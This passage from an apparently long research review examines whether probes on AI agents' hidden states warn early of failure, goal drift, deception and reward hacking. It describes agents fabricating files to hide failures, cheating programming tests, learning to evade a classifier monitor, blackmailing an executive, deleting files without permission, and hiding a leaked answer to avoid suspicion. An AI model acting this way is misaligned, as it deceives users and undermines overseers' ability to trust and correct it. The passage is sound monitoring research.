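Like Probe A in the hypothetical coding run, the TextCraft probe may only detect hard tasks, such as those with long recipes. If so, it would also work on new tasks. Keeping some tasks out of training prevents a probe from memorizing which tasks fail, but not from learning what hard tasks have in common.

Comparing runs of the same task would avoid this problem. Ruan and colleagues had several runs of each task, but they report AUROCs only for all tasks pooled together. A formula from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gives the weight of same-task comparisons in such a figure:

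AUROC_pooled = w × AUROC_within + (1 − w) × AUROC_between

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs come from the same task. With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, w is at most 1%, so if the TextCraft probe's within-task AUROC were 0.5 instead of 0.86, the pooled AUROC would change by less than 0.004.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the within-task comparison for two coding agents, using ten runs of each task from the collection by Silva and colleagues. They trained linear probes on hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal. A probe given a feature containing the outcome reached 1.000, so the method itself worked. The hidden states also revealed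 almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on.

The same thing happens when a model solves a math problem in a single response. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, analyzed 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe on the first four tokens of the response predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. On a larger collection of answers by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each attempt by how often other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the attempt itself. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found a sharp drop when it compared only attempts at the same question.

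Three of the 22 problems that Bulut could test individually were exceptions. Probes fitted to each of these problems separated successes from failures after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78–0.92, though failures were rare. In two of the three, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. A probe can therefore give early warning about a particular attempt, at least when the failure looks different from the start.

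The probes in TextCraft and WebShop may have detected more than difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not retest them, and failure may be easier to detect in weaker models. Across 17 models, predictors based on the visible transcript did worse within tasks as the models became more capable (a correlation of −0.662). The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models in *Doomed from the Start* are small, so their failures may also be easier to predict.

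The WebShop result for Qwen3-1.7B is another reason for caution. The AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.896 in two steps even though the request was available from the beginning, so information that arrived during the run probably helped. But that information could still be about the task rather than the individual run, since all four runs may get similarly unhelpful search results if the requested product is hard to find.

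The studies of agents differ in how well they control for these explanations:

| Study | Repeated runs of a task | New tasks in the test | Position in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Four or eight, pooled with other tasks | Yes | Separate probe for each step |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | None mentioned in the abstract | Yes, including new task types | Step number removed |
| Kaur and colleagues | Repeated continuations, used only for labels | Yes, in ScienceWorld | Separate probe for each step |
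| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Ten, compared within each task | Yes | Fixed number of turns |

Only the last study holds task difficulty fixed. The first three do not report even the weaker alternative of matching tasks by difficulty.

A probe that detects difficulty can still save tokens, but meeting a recall target does not ensure that the agent can complete hard tasks. Suppose 360 of 400 successful runs are on easy tasks and 40 are on hard ones. A cascade that stopped every run on a hard task and no others would have a recall of 90%, but the agent would complete no hard tasks.

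If difficulty is the useful signal, an operator may do better by choosing tasks than by stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two by replaying recorded runs with a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when priority went to those that looked easy and likely to use few tokens, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not increase the number solved. To do so, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

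### Failure and drift

A probe that predicts which runs will fail might still not detect drift, because an agent can fail while pursuing its assigned goal and can pass after departing from its instructions. If the agent that searched a manager's mailbox in Cao and colleagues' example then wrote a good email, a grader that checked only the email would record a success. A probe trained on those grades would learn to classify such runs as successful.

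*Goal-Drift Probes* also predicts whether a run will fail. It separates failures into several kinds and finds that the directions that predict them are similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79. The paper interprets this as a single "about-to-fail" direction. Such a direction could be useful as a general alarm, but it would do little to help an operator tell whether the agent had lost track of its goal or was still pursuing it badly. The directions could also be similar because of a common cause, such as task difficulty.

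## Can a probe tell early that an agent will deceive or cheat?

To detect deception or cheating, researchers need labels for what the agent did, not for whether it passed. Two 2026 studies trained monitors on such labels. One study's monitor could often tell in advance whether an agent would mislead the user or admit failure, but the study's figures don't show how early the signal appears. The other study's monitor detected cheating on programming tests partway through the agent's last turn, when the agent may already have been writing the cheat.

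### Agents that hide a failure

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave an agent five types of task with a built-in obstacle. In three of them, a tool was broken, the supplied file lacked the necessary information, or the agent found a decoy file on the local machine. The other two were longer workflows in which the agent had no download tool or needed a file that did not exist. The agent was not instructed to deceive, and it could either report the problem or hide it, for instance by guessing an answer or fabricating the missing file.

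The agent used Qwen3-14B and had up to 30 turns. To get enough runs, the researchers had GPT-5.6 write new tasks of the same five types, then reviewed the tasks by hand. They trained the detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500. In each set, half the runs were honest and half were deceptive.

The researchers marked a decisive step in every run, the first step at which the agent's behavior reveals the outcome. In a deceptive run this might be when the agent creates a fake file, and in an honest run it is when the agent admits the problem. The detector reads only the steps before the decisive one. Because both kinds of run have a decisive step, the researchers could line them up. They don't report checking how consistently they marked these steps, and if a mark were one step late, the detector would read some of the deception itself.

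The detector works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states over the tokens the agent wrote in each step, then over the steps. Do this separately at every layer.
2. Train a small network to measure how similar two runs are, so that runs with the same outcome look alike and runs with different outcomes do not. An extra penalty discourages the network from relying on the type of task.
3. Compare each new run with all the honest and all the deceptive training runs.

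The paper defines the score as a difference between two statistical distances. For a single new run, it simplifies to

score = 2 × (average similarity to deceptive runs − average similarity to honest runs) + constant

A run with an average similarity of 0.7 to the deceptive runs and 0.4 to the honest ones scores 0.6 plus the constant. The constant is the same for every run, so it does not affect the AUROC.

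### How early is the signal?

Li and colleagues trained eight versions of the detector. One used every step before the decisive one, and the other seven left out the last of those steps, the last two, and so on, up to the last seven. The researchers also applied all eight versions, without retraining, to the first few steps of each run.

| Steps the detector reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All steps before the decisive step | 0.894 |
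| All except the last seven of those | 0.904 |
| The first step only | 0.512 (average of eight detectors) |
| The first ten steps | 0.800 (average of eight detectors) |

The second row suggests a strong signal long before the deception, while the third shows almost none at the start. Both can be true because the tests count steps from different ends of the run. If a run has 17 steps before the decisive one, leaving out the last seven leaves the first ten, but if it has eight, only the first is left. The 0.904 result therefore mixes readings from different points in the runs.

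It also excludes short runs, because a run needs at least eight steps before the decisive one to have anything left after the cut. The paper does not give the number of runs in each test, but the two longer workflows probably supply most of those that remain. These runs also seem easier to classify. All eight detectors had their highest AUROC when the last seven steps were missing, regardless of which steps they were trained on. Even the detector trained on all the steps scored 0.899 on that test, compared with 0.894 when tested on all the steps. The similar AUROCs in the first two rows are therefore weak evidence that the signal is equally strong at both points within the same run.

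Run length may also help the detector. If deceptive agents usually search longer before their decisive step, the detector can recognize longer runs from position information in the hidden states, an advantage a live monitor would not have. The tests on the first few steps avoid this problem because they use the same number of steps from every run. The AUROC of 0.800 after ten steps is therefore the better estimate of what a live monitor could achieve on runs that last that long without their outcome becoming clear.

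Li and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.512 to 0.800 as a signal that grows as the agent works. Part of the increase would occur even with a constant signal, because averaging over more steps reduces noise. But if the noise were independent between steps, averaging over ten of them would raise an AUROC of 0.512 to only about 0.54. The signal may grow, but two other factors could also explain the rise. Short runs end before the tenth step, so the AUROC at that step comes from a different group of runs than the AUROC at the first. The researchers also trained every detector on averages that usually covered several steps, so the detectors may perform poorly on a single step even if it contains the signal. Following a fixed group of long runs, with a new detector trained for each number of steps, would separate these explanations.

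The paper reports that most detectors performed close to chance on the first eleven steps, although all eight scored between 0.744 and 0.853 on the first ten. It does not explain the drop, which is puzzling because adding one step to an average of ten should change little. The sentence may contain a misprint, since it would match the other figures if it referred to the first step. If it is correct, very few runs may have lasted eleven steps, which would make the scores noisy. With five honest and five deceptive runs, for example, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of 0.19.

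But if long runs were scarce, the 0.904 result would be harder to explain. Most of the runs in that test would have only eight to ten steps before the decisive one, so the detector would be using just the first one to three steps, where the signal should still be weak. Run length would then be a more likely explanation for the high score. The number of runs at each point would show whether long runs were scarce.

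### What the detector may be responding to

Li and colleagues ran no transcript baseline, so it is unclear whether the hidden states revealed anything that a reader of the same steps would have missed.

The detector may also have learned which tasks provoke deception. The model always chose its most probable next token, so repeated attempts at one task should be nearly identical. The honest and deceptive runs must therefore come mostly from different tasks, which rules out comparing runs of the same task, the test that exposed the weakness of several failure probes. The near-chance result at the first step is some evidence that the detector isn't just recognizing tasks, because the agent has already read the task by then. This evidence holds only if the detectors work properly on a single step.

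The detector may be responding to persistence rather than deception. In all five types of task, the honest response is to report a problem, and deceptive agents often carry on instead. A detector that recognized agents unlikely to give up could therefore do well without detecting anything specific to deception. Testing it on tasks that an agent can honestly complete after several retries would distinguish the two.

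The detector also raised many false alarms. At the threshold the researchers used for steering, it flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs and 48 of the 250 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. Half the runs in this test set were deceptive, and 82% of the alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs were deceptive, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 19%.

### Steering toward honesty

The researchers then steered the 264 flagged runs. The steering direction was again the honest mean minus the deceptive mean, averaged over the five task types. They multiplied this direction by two and added it to the latest token's hidden state at every layer as the agent continued.

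| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Across the whole test set, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50% to 27%. This drop is reasonable evidence that the direction influences behavior, but it would be stronger with a control, such as a push of the same size in an unrelated direction, which Esakkiraja and colleagues used in their tool-call experiments. The researchers chose the steering strength using results from the same test runs, so the effect may be smaller on new runs.

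The 13 honest runs that became deceptive are a serious problem for practical use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would be deceptive without steering. At the rates in this experiment, steering would make about 26 of those runs honest but about 49 honest runs deceptive, raising the total to about 74. Steering would reduce deception only if more than about 9% of runs were deceptive without it. These estimates depend on only 48 honest runs, but they show why an intervention that works on a balanced test set could do harm in ordinary use.

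### Cheating on programming tests

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 runs of a coding agent that sometimes passed its tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming-contest problem and saw the test results between turns. In one version, it could also edit the test file. In the other, that file was read-only, so the agent could cheat only through its solution, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code.

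The instructions encouraged cheating. Both versions told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also allowed it to print the expected outputs. Without that permission, the share of read-only runs with a shortcut fell from about 22% to 0.9%, so much of the cheating in that version was compliance with the prompt rather than drift. When the agent could edit the tests, removing the encouragement made little difference. Shortcuts appeared in 19.5% of those runs without it, compared with 16.3% with it.

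Each run has two labels, assigned mainly by GPT-5.4. The first records whether the agent attempted a shortcut, and the second records whether the shortcut succeeded, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. A human annotator agreed with the first label in 97% of a sample of 305 runs.

The choice of label matters because most attempts to cheat failed when the agent could edit the tests. In those test runs, 333 of 2,478 attempts succeeded. When a monitor is trained to recognize successful cheating, failed attempts count as examples of good behavior. One such monitor had an AUROC of 0.303 for attempts, so it usually ranked them below honest runs. The same design trained on attempts scored 0.962. Studies of drift should label attempts, because an agent that tries to rewrite its tests has departed from the task whether or not it succeeds.

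Jiang and colleagues also controlled for task difficulty by calculating the AUROC separately for each of 239 problems that had both honest and cheating runs, then averaging the results. Probe A, whose score depends only on the task, would get 0.5 on this measure. Their main live monitor is a linear probe that scores each token in the final turn. The run's score is the average of the eight highest token scores so far and can be updated as the agent writes.

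The table shows this monitor's within-problem AUROC at different points in the final turn.

| Final turn written | Whole run completed | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 87% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

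The AUROC of 0.794 at 10% of the final turn was measured later than it sounds, because on average the agent was already about halfway through the run and its previous turns were still in its context. If an agent had tampered with the tests in its first turn, the monitor could flag it at the very start of the final turn for that reason. With read-only tests, the AUROC starts much closer to chance and rises as the agent writes its code. A monitor that recognizes a shortcut as the agent writes it would produce this pattern, though the pattern is also compatible with some advance warning.

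Jiang and colleagues state that their test "does not measure lead time relative to the onset of an individual shortcut action". Their labels describe the final files and don't record the token at which the cheating began, so a monitor that fires halfway through the turn might have fired before or after that point.

The percentages also depend on the turn's total length, which is known only after the turn ends. When the agent could edit the tests, cheating turns tended to be shorter, and ranking runs only by how short the final turn was gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.784.

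For finished turns, the visible files are nearly as useful for detecting cheating as the hidden states. A simple classifier using 22 features of the code and tests had an AUROC of 0.985, against 0.987 for the live monitor, and combining the two raised it to 0.997. For unfinished turns, the researchers compared the live monitor only with another probe, which reads the hidden states after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully and the answer "Yes" is filled in. The live monitor did better from the halfway point on, with 0.949 against 0.902 at 75% of the turn. But the researchers didn't compare it with a text classifier at the same points, so these results don't show that the hidden states revealed the cheating sooner than the text did.

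Despite the high AUROCs, the live monitor missed some attempts. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of finished honest runs, it caught 92% of attempts overall and 71% of those with editable tests. At 0.1%, it caught 79% overall and 41% of those with editable tests. There are no corresponding figures for unfinished turns, where a warning would be most useful.

The monitor kept working when the researchers used it in training. They penalized the model whenever the monitor's score was high, which gave the model an incentive to evade detection as well as to stop cheating. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. A penalty from a word-count classifier failed in the same setting. The model learned to write shortcuts largely without comments, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The hidden-state monitor, which was not used in that training,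 still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. With weak penalties, much of the cheating continued under either kind of internal monitor.

### When the label describes the model

An earlier study reports that signals of reward hacking often appear early in a response, but its labels make the timing hard to interpret. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They trained a control version of each on ordinary instructions and a hack version on examples of gaming a scoring rule. They also trained mixed versions, with such examples making up 5% to 90% of the training data.

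The monitor converts the hidden states into sparse features, which are meant to correspond to separate concepts. A linear classifier then uses these features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. As the models wrote out their reasoning, this probability was high near the start in Llama and gradually fell, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. In Falcon it rose late when the training data contained few hacking examples and was steadier when the data contained many. Each model's pattern was similar across reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

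However, the classifier learned to tell which version of the model had written the text. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this differs from labeling what an individual run did. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states even while the model writes a harmless sentence, so a high score at the start of Llama's reasoning may only identify the hack version. The version was fixed before the model read the prompt, so identifying it doesn't show when the model would begin to cheat. The late rise in Qwen's score may likewise show where the two versions write most differently.

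Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor with behavior by having GPT-4o judge whether each complete answer was a hack. Excluding the control versions, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.760 to 0.961 when the models answered directly. F1 can be high without much skill when hacks are common. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.947. Because each answer received only one judgment, the comparison doesn't show when a hack began, so it can't be used to measure how much advance warning, if any, the monitor gave.

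### Emotion directions in Claude

Developers have also looked for internal warnings in their own models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states for 171 emotion words. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then recorded its hidden states as it processed the stories. A high projection onto the "desperate" direction means that the concept is active, but does not imply that the model feels anything.

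In one example, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The projection for "desperate" started low and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would work only on the test inputs, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

This is the kind of within-run change that Probe B showed in the hypothetical coding run, and it has the same problem. The projection rose after failed tests, and those failures were visible in the transcript. It spiked when the model was already considering the cheat, so the spike may not have preceded the first written sign of cheating. Anthropic illustrates the timing with a single run and gives no false-alarm rate, although it suggests that such projections could serve as an early warning.

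Steering showed that the direction affects behavior. Pushing the hidden states toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often on similar tasks, and pushing them toward "calm" made it cheat less. With "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed. A transcript monitor looking for signs of desperation would have missed these cases, although the reasoning might still have described the shortcut.

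A desperation monitor would also react to harmless text. In a test where the model played an email assistant, the projection onto the desperation direction rose when the model read desperate messages from other people, and again as it decided to blackmail an executive. Anthropic also found that emotion directions mostly reflect the current or upcoming text instead of a lasting state of the model, which makes them less likely to give a warning many steps ahead.

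Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a clear false alarm. A software fault meant that the model's commands returned no output. The projection for "desperate" built up over 847 attempts as the model tried increasingly elaborate workarounds, but the model ended the run by apologizing for being unable to answer. In another run, the projection rose while the model tried and failed to prove an unprovable inequality, and dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial special case. The system card reports that such rises preceded undesirable behavior "in some cases", but not how often.

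The published curves are also too smooth to establish a short lead. Anthropic averaged the projections over 500 tokens in the inequality run and 2,000 in the other. If each average was centered on its token, a sudden rise could appear to begin up to 250 or 1,000 tokens too early.

Other misbehavior had nearly the opposite signal. Anthropic examined coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. On the turns just before these actions, projections for positive emotions were higher than on comparison turns, and those for negative emotions were lower. Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less likely. A monitor based only on desperation would probably miss these actions.

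The comparison turns came from similar sessions, but in each one the model went on to write out its reasoning before acting. The difference may therefore indicate whether the model is about to stop and think, which Anthropic found reduces destructive actions. That would still give useful warning one turn ahead. However, the published result is an average difference between groups of turns, so it does not show how often a monitor could identify a particular turn.

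A strong signal can also precede good behavior. In one session, a feature for unsafe code became active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model refused to continue more often. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. A monitor that treated every high reading as a sign of coming misconduct would flag some runs in which the model was about to stop.

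In the system card's most informative case for timing, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search. Features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, before the model submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. An alarm at that point would have been too late to prevent the leak but early enough to stop the submission. A rule that checked the search results for forbidden records could have raised the same alarm without reading hidden states.

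## Does the internal measure move first within a run?

Anthropic's example of the leaked answer follows internal signals through a single run. To show that internal change generally comes before drift, researchers have to record when each occurs in many runs. The closest attempt is *Plans Fade Fast*, in which Mehta and Datta tracked how strongly an agent's plan still affected its hidden states. In runs where the agent strayed from its plan, this measure dropped an average of more than four steps before the straying. But the measure drops in runs generally, so the earlier drop may be unrelated to the straying.

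### Replaying a run without its plan

The agent used Llama-3.1-70B and worked in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Early in each run, the researchers asked it to list the actions it would take. Their request and the agent's plan then stayed in its input. To measure the effect of this exchange, they used a method they call replay pairing:

1. Let the agent carry out its run, and record the hidden state just before it writes each action.
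2. Rebuild the same history without the plan exchange. Keep the agent's other thoughts, its actions and the simulator's replies.
3. Give the model this shorter history at each step, record the hidden state at the same point, and discard whatever the model writes.
4. Compare the two hidden states at each step.

The comparison uses cosine distance, which Mehta and Datta call the contrast:

contrast = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (|h_A| × |h_B|)

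Here h_A is the state with the plan exchange, h_B is the state without it, and the vertical bars mean length. The contrast is 0 if the two states point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For the two-number states (3, 1) and (1, 2), it is 1 − 5/7.07, or 0.29.

Before the plan, the two histories were identical and the contrast was practically zero. The contrast averaged 0.453 across 80 tasks and 15 layers at the first action after the plan, then fell to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068, on 20 tasks.

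This does not show that the model forgot the plan, because by the second action both histories end with the same thought, action and simulator reply, which makes the hidden states more alike. The agent also wrote that thought after making the plan, so replaying it may put parts of the plan back into the history that was supposed to lack them. Some of the first reading of 0.453 may have little to do with what the plan contained, because removing the exchange shortens the history and shifts the position of every later token. Replacing the exchange with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effects of length and position from the effect of the plan's content.

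### A lead that a step counter could match

Mehta and Datta had Claude Opus 4.6 score from 0 to 1 how well the agent's behavior matched the plan, and counted the first score below 0.5 as the first deviation. In the 31 runs with a deviation, the contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before it (median 5). The contrast fell first in 23 of the 31 runs (74.2%).

A measure that always falls early can produce figures like these. Suppose the contrast drops below 0.05 at the fourth action after the plan in every run, whether or not the agent deviates, and deviations are equally likely at each of the first 16 actions. The drop then comes before 75% of deviations (12 of every 16). The average deviation comes at action 8.5, so the average lead is 4.5 steps. These timings are invented, but they nearly reproduce the published figures without any link between the contrast and the deviations.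 An alarm set to go off at the fourth action of every run would do as well, and it would give a false alarm in every run where the agent kept to its plan.

Elapsed time explains much of the variation in the real contrast, but the contrast also varies between runs for other reasons. After the first action, the number of steps since the plan accounted for 57.5% of the variation at one middle layer, while a linear model given the hidden state accounted for 84.7% on tasks it had not trained on. The lag analysis does not test whether the variation unexplained by time is related to deviations.

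It also gives no false-alarm rate, because it covers only runs in which the agent deviated. If the judge scored one run for each of the 80 tasks, there should be 49 runs without deviation to compare. Each could be given a pretend onset, taken from a run that did deviate, and the lead calculated in the same way. A similar lead before the pretend onsets would mean that the contrast did not predict deviation.

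Ecologists face a related problem when they look for signs that a population is about to collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that could collapse by chance even though their environment never got worse, then selected 266 that did collapse. Two standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (how closely each measurement resembles the previous one), appeared more often in these 266 than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must first move far from its usual size, which raises both statistics. But most populations that start to move away from their usual size recover, so a forecaster who relied on these signs would often have been wrong.

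A monitor that ranks runs well can still fail when it has to limit false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an agent that had just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. The lag analysis reports neither an AUROC nor a detection rate under a false-alarm limit. It also relies on a single language-model judge, and if that judge labeled drift late, the internal measure's lead would appear longer than it was.

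Mehta and Datta call the lag analysis "a retrospective diagnostic, not a deployable early-warning result". They also found that the pattern does not hold for every model. In Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it acts, the contrast grew during the run and reached about 0.13 by the last measured actions. This result comes from only 15 tasks, with longer runs, but it is enough to show that an alarm for falling contrast cannot be assumed to work on another model.

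### Does losing the plan matter?

If agents strayed because their plans lost influence, keeping the plan in context should make them stray less. Mehta and Datta tested this by comparing four ways of managing the agent's history, with 150 ALFWorld runs for each.

| What the agent's input contains | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
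| The same, plus the plan exchange | 20.7% |
| The same, plus a reminder whenever a probe for the contrast fired | 24.7% |

Reminding the agent of its plan, an average of 6.1 times per run, added only four successes in 150 runs. The shortened histories also lacked most of what the agent had seen and done, so it may have failed because it no longer knew which cupboards it had searched. A separate experiment on 30 tasks avoids some of this ambiguity. Repeating the plan, either when the probe fired or all the time, changed the number of solved tasks by at most one.

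Steering had no clear effect either. At the weakest setting, pushing hidden states along the direction associated with the contrast changed success from 54.7% to 56.0%. Success rose by an average of 8.9 points in the first three of five rounds and fell by an average of 10 in the last two. Stronger settings lowered success by 3.3 points. The contrast may therefore be mostly a by-product of a growing history and have little influence on whether the agent completes its task.

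### Alignment with the assigned task

A falling measure is more relevant if it describes the agent's relation to its task. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a measure in *Drift No More: Spectral Locking for Long-Horizon Open-Weight Multi-Agent AI*. They ran 200 conversations in which ten agents, all using Qwen3-8B, worked together. They gave the model descriptions of the task, each agent's role and the current shared state of the work. For each description, they kept the few directions that captured most of the variation in the model's hidden states. An agent's alignment is the cosine similarity between its own hidden state and these directions.

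Three language models labeled each turn as coherent or drifted. Alignment averaged 0.81 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones. The researchers report that 87% of failures occurred within two turns of alignment falling below 0.55. They take this as a sign that the internal change precedes the visible drift.

Alignment averages about 0.81 before the drift and 0.43 on the drifted turn. If most conversations are close to these averages, alignment will often cross 0.55 on the drifted turn itself. Such a failure counts as within two turns of the crossing, but the lead time is zero. The 87% is also a share of failures, so it does not measure how often alignment fell without a failure. Some turns may be unlabeled, because the labels cover 14,832 turns, or about 74 per conversation, and every conversation had more than 100.

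One example looks more like early warning. At turn 47, an agent whose job was to write to the team's shared memory began answering users directly. Its alignment with its role had fallen from 0.83 at turn 42 to 0.39 at turn 47. The drop could have given a useful warning if it was steady, but not if it was concentrated at turn 47, and the two values do not show which happened.

The evidence that the directions affect performance is stronger. Steering agents toward them raised the average score on a memory benchmark to 54.1, compared with 47.8 for the same number of random directions. This result does not show whether the internal change comes before the behavioral drift.

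### Movement before a hostile message

Other researchers have measured how far the hidden state moves between turns, without choosing a direction in advance. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) uses this movement to detect attacks in which a user builds trust, steers toward a forbidden subject, and then makes a harmful request. The monitor reads the hidden state at the end of each user message and calculates five features from the sequence of states. The table shows the features' values at the third turn of an imaginary conversation with the states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 5).

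| Feature | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Latest movement | Distance from the previous state | 3.16 |
| Similarity | Cosine similarity to the previous state | 0.89 |
| Path length | Sum of all movements so far | 5.40 |
| Acceleration | Latest movement minus the one before | 0.93 |
| Average movement | Path length divided by the number of movements | 2.70 |

A classifier built from decision trees combines these features with the hidden state. It raises an alarm when its estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5. On artificial conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five features increased the share of attacks it detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with false alarms in 3.5% of harmless conversations.

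Kulkarni calculated lead time with the usual formula, taking the first openly hostile turn as the onset. The results cover four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters.

| Average length of the steering phase | Attacks flagged before the hostile turn | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 turns | 22–26% | 0.1–0.3 turns |
| 6.7 turns | 66–83% | 1.2–1.6 turns |

A longer steering phase gives the monitor more evidence, but also more chances to fire before the hostile turn for any reason. A false-alarm rate for harmless conversations of the same length would show how much each contributes, but the lead-time results do not include one. The leads are also short compared with the uncertainty about when the hostility begins. When three other language models relabeled 531 turns as benign, steering or hostile, their agreement with the original labels was only moderate to substantial (kappa of 0.66 to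 0.69).

With Llama 3.1 70B and the shorter steering phases, the monitor flagged 44% of gradually escalating attacks early, but only 15% of attempts to misuse tools. In the tool attacks, the alarm came on average 0.3 turns after the hostile message. The tool attacks are probably the most relevant to agents, because an agent's ordinary work consists largely of tool calls.

Path length has a similar weakness to the decaying contrast because it can only grow. Harmless conversations also move the hidden state, so many will cross a fixed threshold if they last long enough. With path length alone, Kulkarni's monitor caught 99–100% of attacks but also flagged 29–62% of harmless conversations.

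The full classifier did much better on data like its training data, but when trained only on artificial conversations, it flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Retraining with real chats reduced its false alarms on that source to 5–7%, and it then caught 52–58% of the attacks there. The early-warning figures come entirely from artificial conversations, because the real ones have no labels for the steering phase.

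A more basic problem with applying these results to drift is that the onset is the user's hostile message, and the model may refuse to comply. In one of Kulkarni's sample conversations, the assistant declines to explain how to avoid a security system. An early alarm would have been right about where the user was heading, even though the model never departed from its instructions. This fits with what Lu and colleagues found, that the latest user message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis. To test whether an internal change precedes the model's own departure, researchers could send the same hostile messages many times and compare the conversations in which the model complied with those in which it refused.

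### Curvature and spread

In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied movement in conversations without an attacker. Their models solved math and coding problems whose details arrived over several turns, and worked as customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. The researchers recorded one hidden state per turn, at the end of the user's input, and calculated two measures.

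Temporal curvature compares the direction of one movement with the direction of the previous movement:

κ_t = (v_t · v_(t−1)) / (|v_t| × |v_(t−1)|), where v_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

A value of 1 means the state kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means it reversed direction. In the imaginary conversation above, the movements are (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), so the curvature is 5/7.07, or 0.71.

The second measure, variance slope, describes whether the states are spreading out. At each turn, the researchers calculated the total variance of the states so far, then fitted a straight line to those values. In the same example, the variance is 2.5 after two states and 6.67 after three, so the slope is 4.17.

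Failed runs had lower average curvature than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. They also had lower variance slopes, though the difference was not statistically significant in the two airline comparisons (p = 0.30 and p = 0.057). Liang and colleagues take this to mean that failing agents reverse direction more often and settle too early on a narrow range of possibilities.

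Random fluctuation can produce negative curvature without the agent reversing a decision. If hidden states fluctuate randomly and independently around a fixed point, a movement away from that point is usually followed by a movement back, and the curvature averages about −0.5 in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lower curvature in failed runs could therefore mean that their states fluctuate around one place while those of successful runs progress steadily. That would also fit the lower variance slopes.

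The timing is harder to establish. The main curvature comparison averages over each whole run, so it includes turns after the agent may already have gone wrong. Failed runs were also longer, so if curvature tends to fall in later turns, their average would be lower for that reason alone. Liang and colleagues number the turns from the start of each run to remove this problem, but that also requires comparing runs at the same turn. They show the measures turn by turn for the math tasks but do not mark when each failure began, so there is no lead time to report.

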